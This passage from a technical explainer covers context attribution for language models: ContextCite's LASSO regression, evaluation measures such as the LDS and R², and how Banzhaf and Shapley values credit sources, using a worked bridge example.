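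If sources stay with probability q instead of one half, the variance is q(1 − q) and the shrinkage becomes λ/(q(1 − q)). The shrinkage is therefore larger when an experiment removes only a few parts at a time. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of communication between language models, uses the same regression to rank 1,152 attention heads, which are components inside a model. Each of its 200 runs switched off about 5% of the heads and measured accuracy on 100 test questions. With λ at 0.0001, the formula gives a shrinkage of about 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. This figure is rough because 200 runs cannot keep 1,152 heads perfectly balanced. The study codes a removed head as 1, so the most important heads have the most negative coefficients. It uses the linear formula only to rank the heads and does not assume that they act independently.

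### What a penalty of 0.01 means in practice

The effect of λ depends on the units of the data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the LASSO in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The documentation for *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso* gives the objective above, including the factor 1/2n, and by default the function doesn't rescale the columns of zeros and ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could have rescaled the data before calling the function, but when describing the method, they give λ as 0.01 without saying whether they did.

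One common step is to standardize each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For coin-flip removals the standard deviation is 1/2, so standardizing halves the shrinkage to 2λ in the original units. Another is to divide the logits by the number of tokens in the answer, then multiply the fitted coefficients by that number to restore the scale, which also multiplies the shrinkage by that number. For an answer of 40 tokens and λ = 0.01, the shrinkage in each case is as follows.

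| Columns | Logits used as they are | Logits divided by 40, coefficients multiplied back |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| Standardized | 0.02 | 0.8 |

If a 40-token answer had the same least-squares coefficients as the bridge example, a shrinkage of 1.6 would leave A and B with 0.4 each and set C to zero, so the result would no longer show that C had made the answer less likely. With a shrinkage of 0.04, C would keep nearly all of its score. Two programs can therefore report the same penalty of 0.01 but identify different sources as important, so anyone comparing their scores needs to check both settings.

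### Fewer runs than sources

With 98 sources, the formula has 99 unknowns, including the intercept. Ordinary least squares needs at least 99 runs to determine them. With only 32 runs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and most of them are useless for predicting the effect of another removal.

A smaller case shows how the LASSO chooses among perfect fits. Suppose there are three sources, the intercept is known to be 0, and there are only two runs. The run with sources 1 and 2 gives a logit of 4, and so does the run with sources 1 and 3. These coefficients all fit:

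| Coefficients of sources 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 2.67, 1.33, 1.33 | 5.33 | 10.67 |
| 0, 4, 4 | 8 | 32 |

With a very small penalty, the LASSO gives almost exactly the first row, which has the smallest sum of sizes and attributes both results to the one source that the runs have in common. Many least-squares programs choose the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, which is the second row and gives credit to all three sources. The LASSO's choice is right if few sources matter. If sources 2 and 3 had contributed 4 each and source 1 nothing, the two runs would have given the same results and the LASSO would have been wrong.

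Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore checked how many sources usually matter. They took 1,000 examples from CNN DailyMail, a set of news articles to summarize, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, where the model answers search queries using a Wikipedia article. They had Llama-3-8B generate the responses. For each sentence of a response, they removed one source at a time and counted the source as relevant if removing it changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. Often only a few sources were relevant, even in long contexts.

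This count probably misses some sources that matter, because it is based on removing sources one at a time. In the bridge example, the count would be zero, since even removing C changes the probability by a factor of only 1.4. The number of sources with non-zero coefficients could therefore be higher than the count in contexts with many duplicates.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the LASSO with ordinary least squares on the same two datasets by measuring prediction errors on removals that neither fit had used. The LASSO produced an accurate formula with fewer runs. This advantage matters more for Natural Questions, whose contexts average 103 sentences, than for CNN DailyMail, whose articles average 32. For a 32-sentence article, 32 random removals take about as much computation as removing each sentence once.

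Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly illustrate the method with a question about the weather in Antarctica, using a context of 98 sentences and only 32 removals. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer. When they plotted the predicted logits against the actual ones, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or missing. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well. It fits less well for A and B in the bridge example. With C missing and zero, one or two copies of the date remaining, the predicted logits are −1, 1 and 3, but the actual logits are −2, 2 and 2. The Antarctica example therefore shows how well the method can work when effects add up, but many contexts will be harder.

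### How the number of runs grows

If only k of the d sources have non-zero coefficients, the LASSO needs on the order of k log d runs, which helps explain why so few can be enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this result from a statistics textbook by Martin Wainwright.

The logarithm is easiest to understand when only one source matters. Suppose one of 98 sources raises the logit by a fixed amount and nothing else affects it. The logit then shows whether that source was present in each run. An irrelevant source has a one-in-two chance of matching this pattern in any run, so the chance that it matches in all of ten runs is 1/1,024. On average, fewer than 0.1 of the 97 irrelevant sources would match every time. Doubling the number of sources requires only one more run to keep the risk of a false match about the same. When k of the d sources matter, there are at most about dᵏ possible sets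 to distinguish, and the logarithm of dᵏ is k log d.

When two sources are relevant, increasing the total number of sources from 98 to 872 raises k log d by less than 50%, although the regression has almost nine times as many coefficients. Increasing the number of relevant sources from two to ten, with the total fixed, multiplies k log d by five.

The figure of 32 runs comes from experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which the method did well even with that few. The theoretical result does not show that 32 runs are enough for any particular context, because it gives the number only up to a constant factor, which they do not state, and noisier data require more runs. The theory also assumes that a linear formula with k non-zero coefficients describes the data, apart from random noise. Liaw and colleagues point out that methods that rely on surrogate models have no formal guarantee of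 accuracy for modern AI models and can fail when sources interact. In a random sample of runs from the bridge example, the errors of plus or minus 1 would act much like noise, and D would often get a small coefficient by chance.

The removals must also be independent of each other. *Feature Adaptation for Sparse Linear Regression* (2023) studies regression with correlated columns, where the LASSO can need far more data than the theoretical minimum even if the columns in only one small group nearly determine one another. Researchers using existing data often cannot avoid such correlations. A removal experiment prevents them by using a separate coin flip to decide whether to remove each source, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues can use the k log d result.

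An experimenter could lose this advantage by always removing some sources together, for instance two sentences that refer to each other. Their columns would then be identical, and the regression could not separate their effects. In an example from scikit-learn's documentation, a regression on two identical columns gives one a coefficient of 0.85 and the other 0. Splitting the 0.85 equally would fit just as well and have the same penalty, so the zero does not mean that the second column is irrelevant. Sentences that are always removed together should count as one source.

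### One set of runs for every statement

To reuse the runs for one statement in an answer, the experimenter adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens to get L and converts the result to a logit:

y = L − log(1 − exp(L)).

Repeating this for each run gives a new column of outcomes. The removal vectors stay the same, so each statement requires a new regression but no new runs of the language model.

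Suppose the answer about the bridge continues "It replaced a ferry", and source D describes a local ferry service. Let the logit of this second sentence be −3 + 5D. Four of the 16 runs would then give these results:

| Sources present | Logit of "1932" | Logit of the ferry sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.5 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | −3 |
| C, D | −3.5 | 2 |
| none | −2 | −3 |

Least squares on all 16 runs still gives A, B, C and D the coefficients 2, 2, −1.5 and 0 for "1932". For the ferry sentence, it gives 0, 0, 0 and 5. D has no effect on the date but is the only source that affects the ferry sentence. One regression for the whole answer would have mixed these effects. Because all the sentences share the same runs, 32 removals require only 32 runs for a five-sentence answer, instead of the 160 needed for separate experiments. The coefficients still describe only direct effects.

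Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) explain in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that a surrogate of this kind applies to a single example, and its coefficients belong to that example's sources. Each different context or newly generated answer therefore needs its own removals and its own fit. The runs add up when one claim requires many attributions. In their tracing experiments, Tang and colleagues kept the coin-flip removals and the penalty of 0.01, and each ContextCite attribution took 64 times as many runs as an attention-based one.

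## Testing the fitted model on new removals

A regression returns coefficients whether or not they describe the language model well. To test them, the experimenter can remove new combinations of sources and compare the regression's predictions with the actual results. Researchers measure the agreement in several ways, and the same coefficients can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Top-k drop, rank correlation and R²

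The top-k log-probability drop measures how much the highest-scoring sources matter together. The experimenter removes the k sources with the highest scores from the full context and records how far the answer's log-probability falls:

drop(k) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k highest-scoring sources).

A larger drop means the method found more influential sources. In the bridge example, the regression scores A and B highest, so setting k = 2 removes both, and the log-probability falls by 3.06.

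The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, takes every source's score into account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took it from research on attributing a model's behaviour to its training data. The experimenter draws m new random removals and predicts the result of each by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, which gives w·v. Then

LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)], [w·v₁, …, w·vₘ] ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces the values in each list with their ranks and measures how well the ranks agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Taking logarithms or logits doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so the LDS is the same on all three scales.

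R² depends on the size of the errors as well. It is most informative on held-out removals, meaning runs that the regression did not use. If yⱼ is the actual logit in held-out run j, ŷⱼ is the predicted logit and ȳ is the mean of the actual logits, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)².

A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A value of 0 means that the formula does no better than predicting the mean every time.

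The bridge example has only 16 subsets, and the fit used all of them, so there is nothing to hold out. But R² over those subsets shows the best that any linear formula can do on random removals. C is present half the time, which contributes a variance of 1.5² × 1/4 = 0.5625 to the logit. At least one of A and B is present three quarters of the time, which contributes 4² × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3. The total is 3.5625. The fitted formula's predictions have a variance of (2² + 2² + 1.5²)/4 = 2.5625, so

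R² = 2.5625/3.5625 ≈ 0.72.

The missing 0.28 comes from the interaction between A and B, which makes every prediction off by 1. More runs would not reduce this error, but adding a term for the pair to the formula could.

The table compares the regression's scores with the leave-one-out scores, and its last two rows use all 16 subsets. For the leave-one-out R², the predicted logit for each subset is the full-context logit of 0.5 minus the scores of all the removed sources.

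| Measure | Regression scores (2, 2, −1.5, 0) | Leave-one-out scores (0, 0, −1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 drop | 3.06 | 1.02 on average |
| LDS | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| R² | 0.72 | −0.12 |

A, B and D all have leave-one-out scores of 0, so picking two of them at random gives A and B only one time in three. The R² is negative because the leave-one-out prediction is off by 4 whenever A and B are both missing, which makes its overall error larger than that of predicting the mean every time.

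### ContextCite's benchmark results

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on answers from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. They scored the sources separately for each sentence of a response, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 removals, and measured the LDS and the top-k drop for k = 1, 3 and 5. They compared ContextCite with four simpler methods:

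- Attention adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to a source, averaged over all the model's attention heads.
- Gradient norm measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the source.
- Semantic similarity compares the meaning of the source with that of the generated sentence, using a separate model.
- Leave-one-out removes each source in turn.

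Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods with only 32 removals, and that more removals could improve it. At k = 1, it could at best tie with leave-one-out, which removes each source in turn and so always finds the largest drop. It could beat leave-one-out only at larger k and on the LDS. It also needed fewer runs for long contexts. On an average TyDi QA article, leave-one-out needs more than five times as many runs as ContextCite with 32 removals.

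Plain attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a user who tested attention on one model could not assume it would work on another. ContextCite also performed best in smaller additional tests, including one on Llama-3-70B.

### Later tests

In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, with 400 examples from each dataset. Averaged attention again did poorly on a Phi model, Phi-3.5-mini. But when they learned a separate weight for each attention head, attention performed about as well as ContextCite's regression with many removals. Simple averaging had evidently obscured the necessary information in the attention weights. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop ContextCite, so this was not an independent test of it.

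In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a separate group, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), compared ContextCite with three other methods, including AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues' fast approximation of leave-one-out scores. The table gives ranges across TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail. In the last column, a value above 1 means ContextCite's top source mattered more than AttriBoT's.

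| Model | ContextCite's LDS | AttriBoT's LDS | ContextCite's top-1 drop divided by AttriBoT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87–0.97 | 0.76–0.88 | 1.0–1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.87–0.96 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.77–0.90 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.9–1.0 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS of the four methods on every model and dataset. On Qwen3 8B, however, removing its top source had only about half the effect of removing AttriBoT's. ContextCite led on this removal test with Llama 3 8B, but that lead is limited evidence in its favor. No method can beat exact leave-one-out scores when only one source is removed (k = 1), so either AttriBoT's approximation of those scores was poor on Llama 3 8B or the two methods ran under different conditions.

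Trinh and colleagues argue that each measure gives higher scores to methods that resemble it. The LDS uses random removals, as ContextCite does, and leave-one-out methods are designed to predict the top-1 drop. A high LDS still shows that ContextCite predicts new removals well, but it is weak evidence that ContextCite is better for other purposes.

They therefore added a measure based on whether the model answers correctly. It combines the accuracy lost when the top k sources are removed with the accuracy recovered when the model sees only those sources. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, a method called TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons and ContextCite in one. Testing the top sources alone helps when some sources are duplicates. In the bridge example, removing A changes nothing, but A alone raises the probability of "1932" from 0.12 to 0.88, while D alone leaves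 it at 0.12.

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable results for ContextCite. It introduces a competing method that uses the results of earlier removals to choose each new one. In every comparison with 40 runs per answer, ContextCite had a smaller top-k drop than both the new method and Kernel SHAP, a regression that weights removals differently. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the top-1 drop per token was 0.43 for ContextCite, 0.52 for the new method and 0.02 for random scores.

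This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, which included neither competitor. The comparison was also uneven. Pan and colleagues fitted the other two methods to the average log-probability per token, the same quantity that the test measures, while ContextCite fits logits. They also ran ContextCite on their own machine and the others through commercial services. They attribute the result to the LASSO needing more runs to pick out the right sources, which is plausible with 40 runs for an article of well over 100 sentences.

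### What each measure misses

The top-k drop hardly tests negative scores. In the bridge example, the regression ranks C last, so for any k up to 3 the result is the same whether C's score is −0.1 or −100. Methods that can't produce negative scores, such as attention and gradient norms, can therefore do well on the top-k drop even though their LDS can be low. If a model attends equally to A, B and C and not at all to D, the attention scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their LDS is only 0.18, compared with 0.81 for the regression.

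The LDS doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. If every score in the bridge example were multiplied by ten, the LDS would still be 0.81, although A's score would now imply that A raises the logit by 20. R² would fall to about −58, even with the best possible intercept. But R² squares errors in logits, so a few runs in which the answer becomes extremely unlikely can dominate the result.

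Neither the LDS nor R² says much about the full context when the test removals take out about half of the sources. The bridge example shows how misleading this can be. Take the full context and the four inputs with one source missing:

| Source removed | Actual logit | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The squared errors sum to 5, while the squared differences from the mean sum to 1.8. R² on these five inputs is therefore −1.78, although it is 0.72 over all 16 subsets. The errors are no larger than elsewhere, but the actual logits vary much less, so errors of the same size lower R² more.

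*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports a similar pattern for training data. The LDS of every method it tested dropped sharply when each removal took out only one training example. The comparison with contexts is loose, because retraining a model adds randomness that scoring a fixed answer does not.

Random removals can also fail to test the most important cause. Suppose ten sources, instead of two, give the date as 1932, and C still gives 1934. A random removal has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking out all ten, so nearly all the variation in the logit comes from C. The best linear formula predicts the effects of random removals almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.97. But it gives each copy of the date a score of only 0.008, even though removing all ten would lower the logit by 4.

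### Evidence marked by people

Another test compares the scores with the passages that people consider evidence. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, and Pan and colleagues checked their method against these marks on 200 questions. The highest-scoring sentence was marked 78% of the time, compared with 5.5% for random scores.

This kind of agreement is reassuring, but it tests corroborative attribution, and a model may not use the evidence that people would. Someone looking for evidence that the bridge opened in 1932 would mark A and B and leave out C, so a method that correctly identified C's effect would not score any higher for it.

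Removal tests and comparisons with reference graphs can rank methods in opposite orders. Semantic similarity did worse than ContextCite in the 2024 removal tests. But when Tang and colleagues compared attributions with reference graphs for the ConFETTI conversations, a single pass of semantic similarity found 58.5% of the original turns, while ContextCite found about 39%. ContextCite may have done worse partly because it used few removals.

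### Checking the scores for one answer

A regression can fail on individual answers even when its benchmark average is good. Users can test for this by holding out some of the removals for each answer and checking how well the regression predicts their effects. If it predicts them badly, users should distrust the scores for that answer.

The experimenter can test the regression without running the language model again. With 64 removals, the experimenter can fit the regression to 48, predict the results of the other 16, and repeat with a different 16 each time until every removal has been tested once. The experimenter can then fit a final regression to all 64.

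R² is unreliable on very small test sets. In the bridge example, the fitted formula has an R² of 0.78 if the four test inputs are the empty context, A with B, A with C, and C with D. Its R² is −0.78 if they are A alone, A with B, A with C, and B with C. The formula's errors are the same size in both cases, but the actual logits vary much more in the first set.

When the predictions fail, refitting the regression with more removals helps show why. If the errors shrink, the regression had too little data. If they level off, as they do at 1 in the bridge example, the sources probably interact in ways that a linear formula cannot describe.

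A low R² can also be harmless. If the language model can answer without the sources, removing them barely changes the logit, so there is little variation to predict and the sources' scores are correctly close to zero. It therefore helps to check the spread of the logits and the typical error in logits alongside R².

Since random removals provide little information about the full context, the experimenter should also remove the top-scoring source from the full context, then the top two, and compare each measured drop with the predicted one. This takes three more runs, including one with nothing removed. In the bridge example, the prediction is wrong when only A is removed but accurate when A and B are both removed, which suggests that B can replace A.

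## What a coefficient averages over

In the bridge example, A adds 4 to the logit when B is missing and nothing when B is present. B is missing from half of the runs, so the regression gives A a coefficient of 2, the average of the two effects. Every coefficient from independent removals is an average of this kind, and the share of sources that the experimenter keeps determines the weight of each case.

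### From least squares to an average effect

For the 16 balanced subsets, each coefficient was the mean logit with the source minus the mean logit without it. The same rule holds if each source stays with any probability p, independently of the others, and there are enough runs to make sampling error negligible. Least squares can then still estimate each coefficient on its own, as Cov(vᵢ, g) / Var(vᵢ). Both the covariance and the variance contain the factor p(1 − p), which cancels and leaves

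wᵢ = E[g | vᵢ = 1] − E[g | vᵢ = 0],

where E stands for the average over random removals. Independence also means that each subset S of the other sources is equally likely with and without source i. The two averages can therefore be combined, subset by subset:

wᵢ = Σ P(S) × [g(S with i) − g(S)].

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other sources, and P(S) is the probability that S is exactly the set of other sources left in the context. The bracketed term is the change in the logit from adding source i to S. The coefficient is therefore source i's average effect on the logit, no matter how strongly the sources interact.

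If p is one half, all 2ᵈ⁻¹ subsets of the other sources are equally likely, and the average is the Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf proposed it in the 1960s to measure a voter's power as the share of coalitions of the other voters in which that voter's support changes the result. ContextCite's scores are therefore estimates of Banzhaf values, except that the LASSO moves each one towards zero by about 0.04.

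*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) credits this link between least squares and Banzhaf values to a 1992 paper by Hammer and Holzman, as do Covert and Lundberg. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) says the 1992 result covers only yes-or-no outcomes that never get worse when a member joins, and gives a short proof that covers any function.

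The derivation also gives a simpler estimate that needs no regression, which is the mean logit with the source minus the mean logit without it. But in a small random sample, C might be present more often with A than without it, and the estimate for A would then include some of C's effect. A regression corrects for such imbalances. Liu, Witter and colleagues compared the two methods on eight tabular datasets, with 20 runs per feature, but did not test language models. On a dataset with 14 features, the median relative squared error was 0.0006 for the regression and 0.048 for the difference in means.

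### The share of sources kept

The average gives more weight to fuller contexts when p is above one half and to emptier ones when p is below it. A adds 4 only when B is missing, which happens with probability 1 − p, so its coefficient is 4(1 − p). E and F help only together, so each has a coefficient of 4p. C always lowers the logit by 1.5, so its coefficient is −1.5 for any p.

| Share kept | A or B | E or F | C |
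|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.6 | −1.5 |
| close to 1 | 0 | 4 | −1.5 |

As p approaches 1, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. As p approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding each source to an empty context. Marichal and Mathonet call this family of coefficients weighted Banzhaf indexes.

Two experimenters can therefore use the same model, context and answer, make no mistakes, and report 2 and 0.4 for the same document. Each regression is accurate for the kind of context it used:

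| Removed | Actual logit | Predicted, p = 0.5 | Predicted, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| A and B | −3.5 | −2.5 | −0.26 |

When p is 0.9, the formula predicts well near the full context but captures almost none of the effect of removing both copies of the date. A and B are both missing from only 1% of runs, so a set of 32 runs has a 72% chance of including no such run. In that case, least squares would usually give both sources a coefficient of exactly 0.

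The study that switched off about 5% of a model's attention heads at a time used a p of about 0.95, so if two heads could fully replace each other, each one's coefficient would be only about 5% of their joint effect. Weighting the runs, as LIME does, has a similar effect to changing p. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe LIME's surrogate as local and ContextCite's as global.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, doesn't require a choice of p. Imagine that the sources enter an empty context one at a time. Each source gets credit for the change in the logit when it enters, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Written as a sum over subsets of the other sources, this is

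φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [g(S with i) − g(S)] / N(S),

where N(S) is the number of subsets of the other sources that are the same size as S. Every size from 0 to d − 1 therefore gets the same total weight, whereas coin flips mostly produce medium-sized subsets. Averaging the coefficient equally over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the same result. For A, the average of 4(1 − p) is 2.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in the bridge example, as they do whenever sources interact only in pairs. A third copy of the date separates them. Suppose D also gives the date as 1932, so that

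g = −2 + 4·max(A, B, D) − 1.5·C.

| Measure | When A gets credit for the 4 | A, B and D | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | never, because B and D remain | 0 each | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Banzhaf | when B and D are both missing, in 1/4 of subsets | 1 each | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley | when A enters before B and D, in 1/3 of orders | 4/3 each | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The full context raises the logit by 2.5, from −2 to 0.5, and only the Shapley values add up to that. Adding the sources one at a time, in any order, leads from the empty context to the full one, so the credits always sum to 2.5. In the order C, A, B, D, for example, they are −1.5, 4, 0 and 0. Since every order gives the same sum, the averages also sum to 2.5.

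Banzhaf values can also add up to more than the total change in the logit. If the logit rose by 4 only when at least two of the three documents were present, adding a given document would raise it for half of the subsets of the other two. Each document's Banzhaf value would be 2, for a sum of 6, while the Shapley values would still be 4/3 each.

Other rules also use up the whole total, such as dividing it equally among all the documents. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, list the four conditions that together leave only the Shapley value:

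- The scores sum to the total effect.
- Sources with identical effects get identical scores.
- A source that never changes anything gets zero.
- If the outcome is the sum of two quantities, each source's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Equal division fails the third condition, because it would reward a document about something else.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression for estimating Shapley values, gives a removal vector that keeps k of the d sources the weight

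π = (d − 1) / (M × k × (d − k)),

where M is the number of vectors that keep k sources. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly for the empty and the full context. This forces the coefficients to sum to the total effect. In the example with three copies, the coefficients must sum to 2.5. C's separate effect is −1.5, and the copies are interchangeable, so they share the remaining 4 equally.

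*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) compares the two regressions. Equal weights with no constraint on the sum of the coefficients give Banzhaf values, while a specific set of unequal weights with that constraint gives Shapley values.

ContextCite and Kernel SHAP assign very different weights when the context is long. With 98 sources, nearly all of ContextCite's runs keep between 39 and 59 of them. If the empty and full contexts are excluded, Kernel SHAP puts only about 8% of its total weight on that range, and about 20% on vectors that keep one source or all but one.

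### How well each predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings using a LASSO for both. Removing the sources that ContextCite ranked highest consistently lowered the log-probability more than removing those Kernel SHAP ranked highest, and ContextCite's advantage was clearest with few removals. This suggests that Kernel SHAP's estimates were noisier, but it doesn't show that exact Shapley values would rank the sources worse. Pan and colleagues' less evenly matched comparison favoured Kernel SHAP, so it is still unclear which weighting is better with few runs.

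The evidence is clearer for predicting the effects of random removals. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper about finding interactions, measured R² on 10,000 random removals per example. The averages below are for HotpotQA, with sentences as sources and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Sentences in the context | R² of Shapley values | R² of Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 |
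| 16–31 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 32–63 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 |

For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, with words as sources and a small classifier, the figures were −17.31 and 0.59. The first row of the table is unlikely to be due to too few runs, since each fit used at least 16,128 and even 15 sentences have only 32,768 subsets. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are meant to sum to the model's output, not to predict the output when sources are missing.

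The example with three copies shows how this can happen. Over all 16 subsets, the Banzhaf formula has an R² of 0.57 and the Shapley formula −0.44. With only A present, the true logit is 2, but the Shapley formula starts from −2, adds 4/3, and predicts −0.67. Its predictions must be exact for the empty and full contexts, which makes them too low in between. The average shortfall over the 16 subsets is 1.5, and raising the intercept by that amount would bring R² up to 0.53. Both formulas put the 16 subsets in the same order, so their LDS is identical. A very low R² for Shapley values may therefore come mainly from the intercept and be a poor measure of whether they rank the sources correctly.

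*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) excludes SHAP from its comparisons because of the *SPEX* results, and describes SHAP's R² as below 0. That is too sweeping for HotpotQA, where two of SHAP's four average R² values were positive.

### Dividing a payment

The sum matters most when there is a fixed amount to divide. Patel and colleagues want search companies that answer questions in prose to pay the publishers whose pages they use, since people who read the answer often don't visit the pages. The money could come from subscriptions or advertising. A company could rescale Banzhaf values to fit its budget, but the scaling factor would vary from question to question. The payments for two questions scored together could then differ from the sum of the payments for each scored separately.

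Exact Shapley values require every subset, and for long lists of documents even approximations take many runs. MaxShapley avoids this by replacing the removal experiment with a simpler function:

1. A language model breaks the answer into key points.
2. It scores how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1.
3. The value of a set of sources for one point is the highest score in the set.
4. The program computes the exact Shapley values for each point and adds them up, with a weight for each point.

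Step 4 needs only sorting and addition. Suppose A supports "the bridge opened in 1932" with a score of 1, B with 0.7, and C and D with 0. A and B both cover the first 0.7, so each gets 0.35. Only A covers the remaining 0.3, so A gets 0.65 in total. Three sources with a score of 1 would get a third each, the same equal split that gives 4/3 each in the bridge example.

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. Two people had marked which sources were relevant. The main comparison was with exact Shapley values, computed by generating and grading a new answer for every subset of sources. On the MuSiQUE dataset, with GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley's top sources had an average overlap of 0.88 with the marked ones, where 1 means identical sets. MaxShapley used 5.4% as many tokens as the exact method, and Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times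 as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. MaxShapley's rankings agreed strongly with the exact method's on two datasets and moderately on the third, MS MARCO.

The exact method is an imperfect standard because a language model graded the answers. In one case, the model gave 0.3 to one answer and 1.0 to another with the same meaning.

A more basic limitation is that MaxShapley never removes a source. It is a corroborative method, meaning that it measures which documents support the answer, so it would give credit to a supporting document that the answering model had ignored. It also can't give a negative score, so C would get 0 for the date, although its Shapley value in the removal experiment is −1.5.

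Shapley values also give publishers a reason to post copies. If two publishers each supply one copy of the date, they get 2 each. If one of them posts a second copy, each copy gets 4/3, so that publisher gets 8/3. Patel and colleagues suggest grouping near-copies if a system pays extra for corroboration. Grouping would help here even without that extra payment.

Some researchers want scores that sum to the total even when no money is involved. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use Shapley values to test whether a model relies on the documents that a search system ranked highest. They argue that a fixed sum makes scores comparable and that any mismatch between the sum of the scores and the total reveals an error in the explanation. But a regression that is constrained to match the total will pass this check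 even if it divides the total wrongly.

### Matching the measure to the decision

If an editor is deciding whether to remove one document and keep the rest, the leave-one-out score directly measures the effect of that change. A's score of 0 is then correct, because B will still be in the context.

Coefficients from random removals are suited to predicting what happens when a context loses many sources at once, ideally with p close to the share that will remain. If random cuts will leave a tenth of the sources, p = 0.1 gives A and B coefficients of 3.6 each and E and F only 0.4 each, because E and F would rarely both remain. These coefficients would understate the value of E and F if a person chose which sources to keep and kept both.

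Shapley values are suited to dividing a fixed total among sources with equal claims, where neither A's owner nor B's should lose their whole share because the other source exists. Shapley values are a poor choice for predicting the effect of a particular removal, because they average over contexts of every size, including nearly empty ones.

With four documents, the experimenter can run all 16 subsets and calculate all three measures exactly. If the context has 98 sentences, the experimenter has to choose a measure before running the model, because removing sentences by coin flip almost never produces the nearly full contexts that leave-one-out scores require.

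## Sources that depend on or duplicate each other

The duplicates A and B each have a coefficient of 2, and so do E and F, the two facts that are useful only together. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to measure how one source's effect changes when the other is present.

### The interaction of a pair

Four runs are enough to measure this for one pair, with all other sources held fixed:

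interaction = g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither).

This is the effect of adding one source when the other is present, minus the effect of adding it when the other is absent. In the table, every source outside the pair is absent.

| Pair | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| E and F | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
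| A and C | 0.5 | 2 | −3.5 | −2 | 0 |

A and B are redundant, meaning that together they add less than the sum of their separate effects. E and F are synergistic, meaning that together they add more than that sum. A and C don't interact in logits, because C lowers the logit by 1.5 whether or not A is present, but in the same four runs their interaction in probability is −0.17.

A negative interaction indicates redundancy only when both sources make the answer more probable. If a second document also gave the date as 1934 and added nothing to C, the interaction of the two would be +1.5, although they are duplicates. When Butler and colleagues looked for redundant training images, they therefore reversed the sign for groups containing an image of a different class from the test image, since those images tend to count against the correct label.

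### What a second copy does

The bridge formula assumes that a second copy of the date adds nothing. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this assumption is nearly right when the sources agree and less accurate when they conflict.

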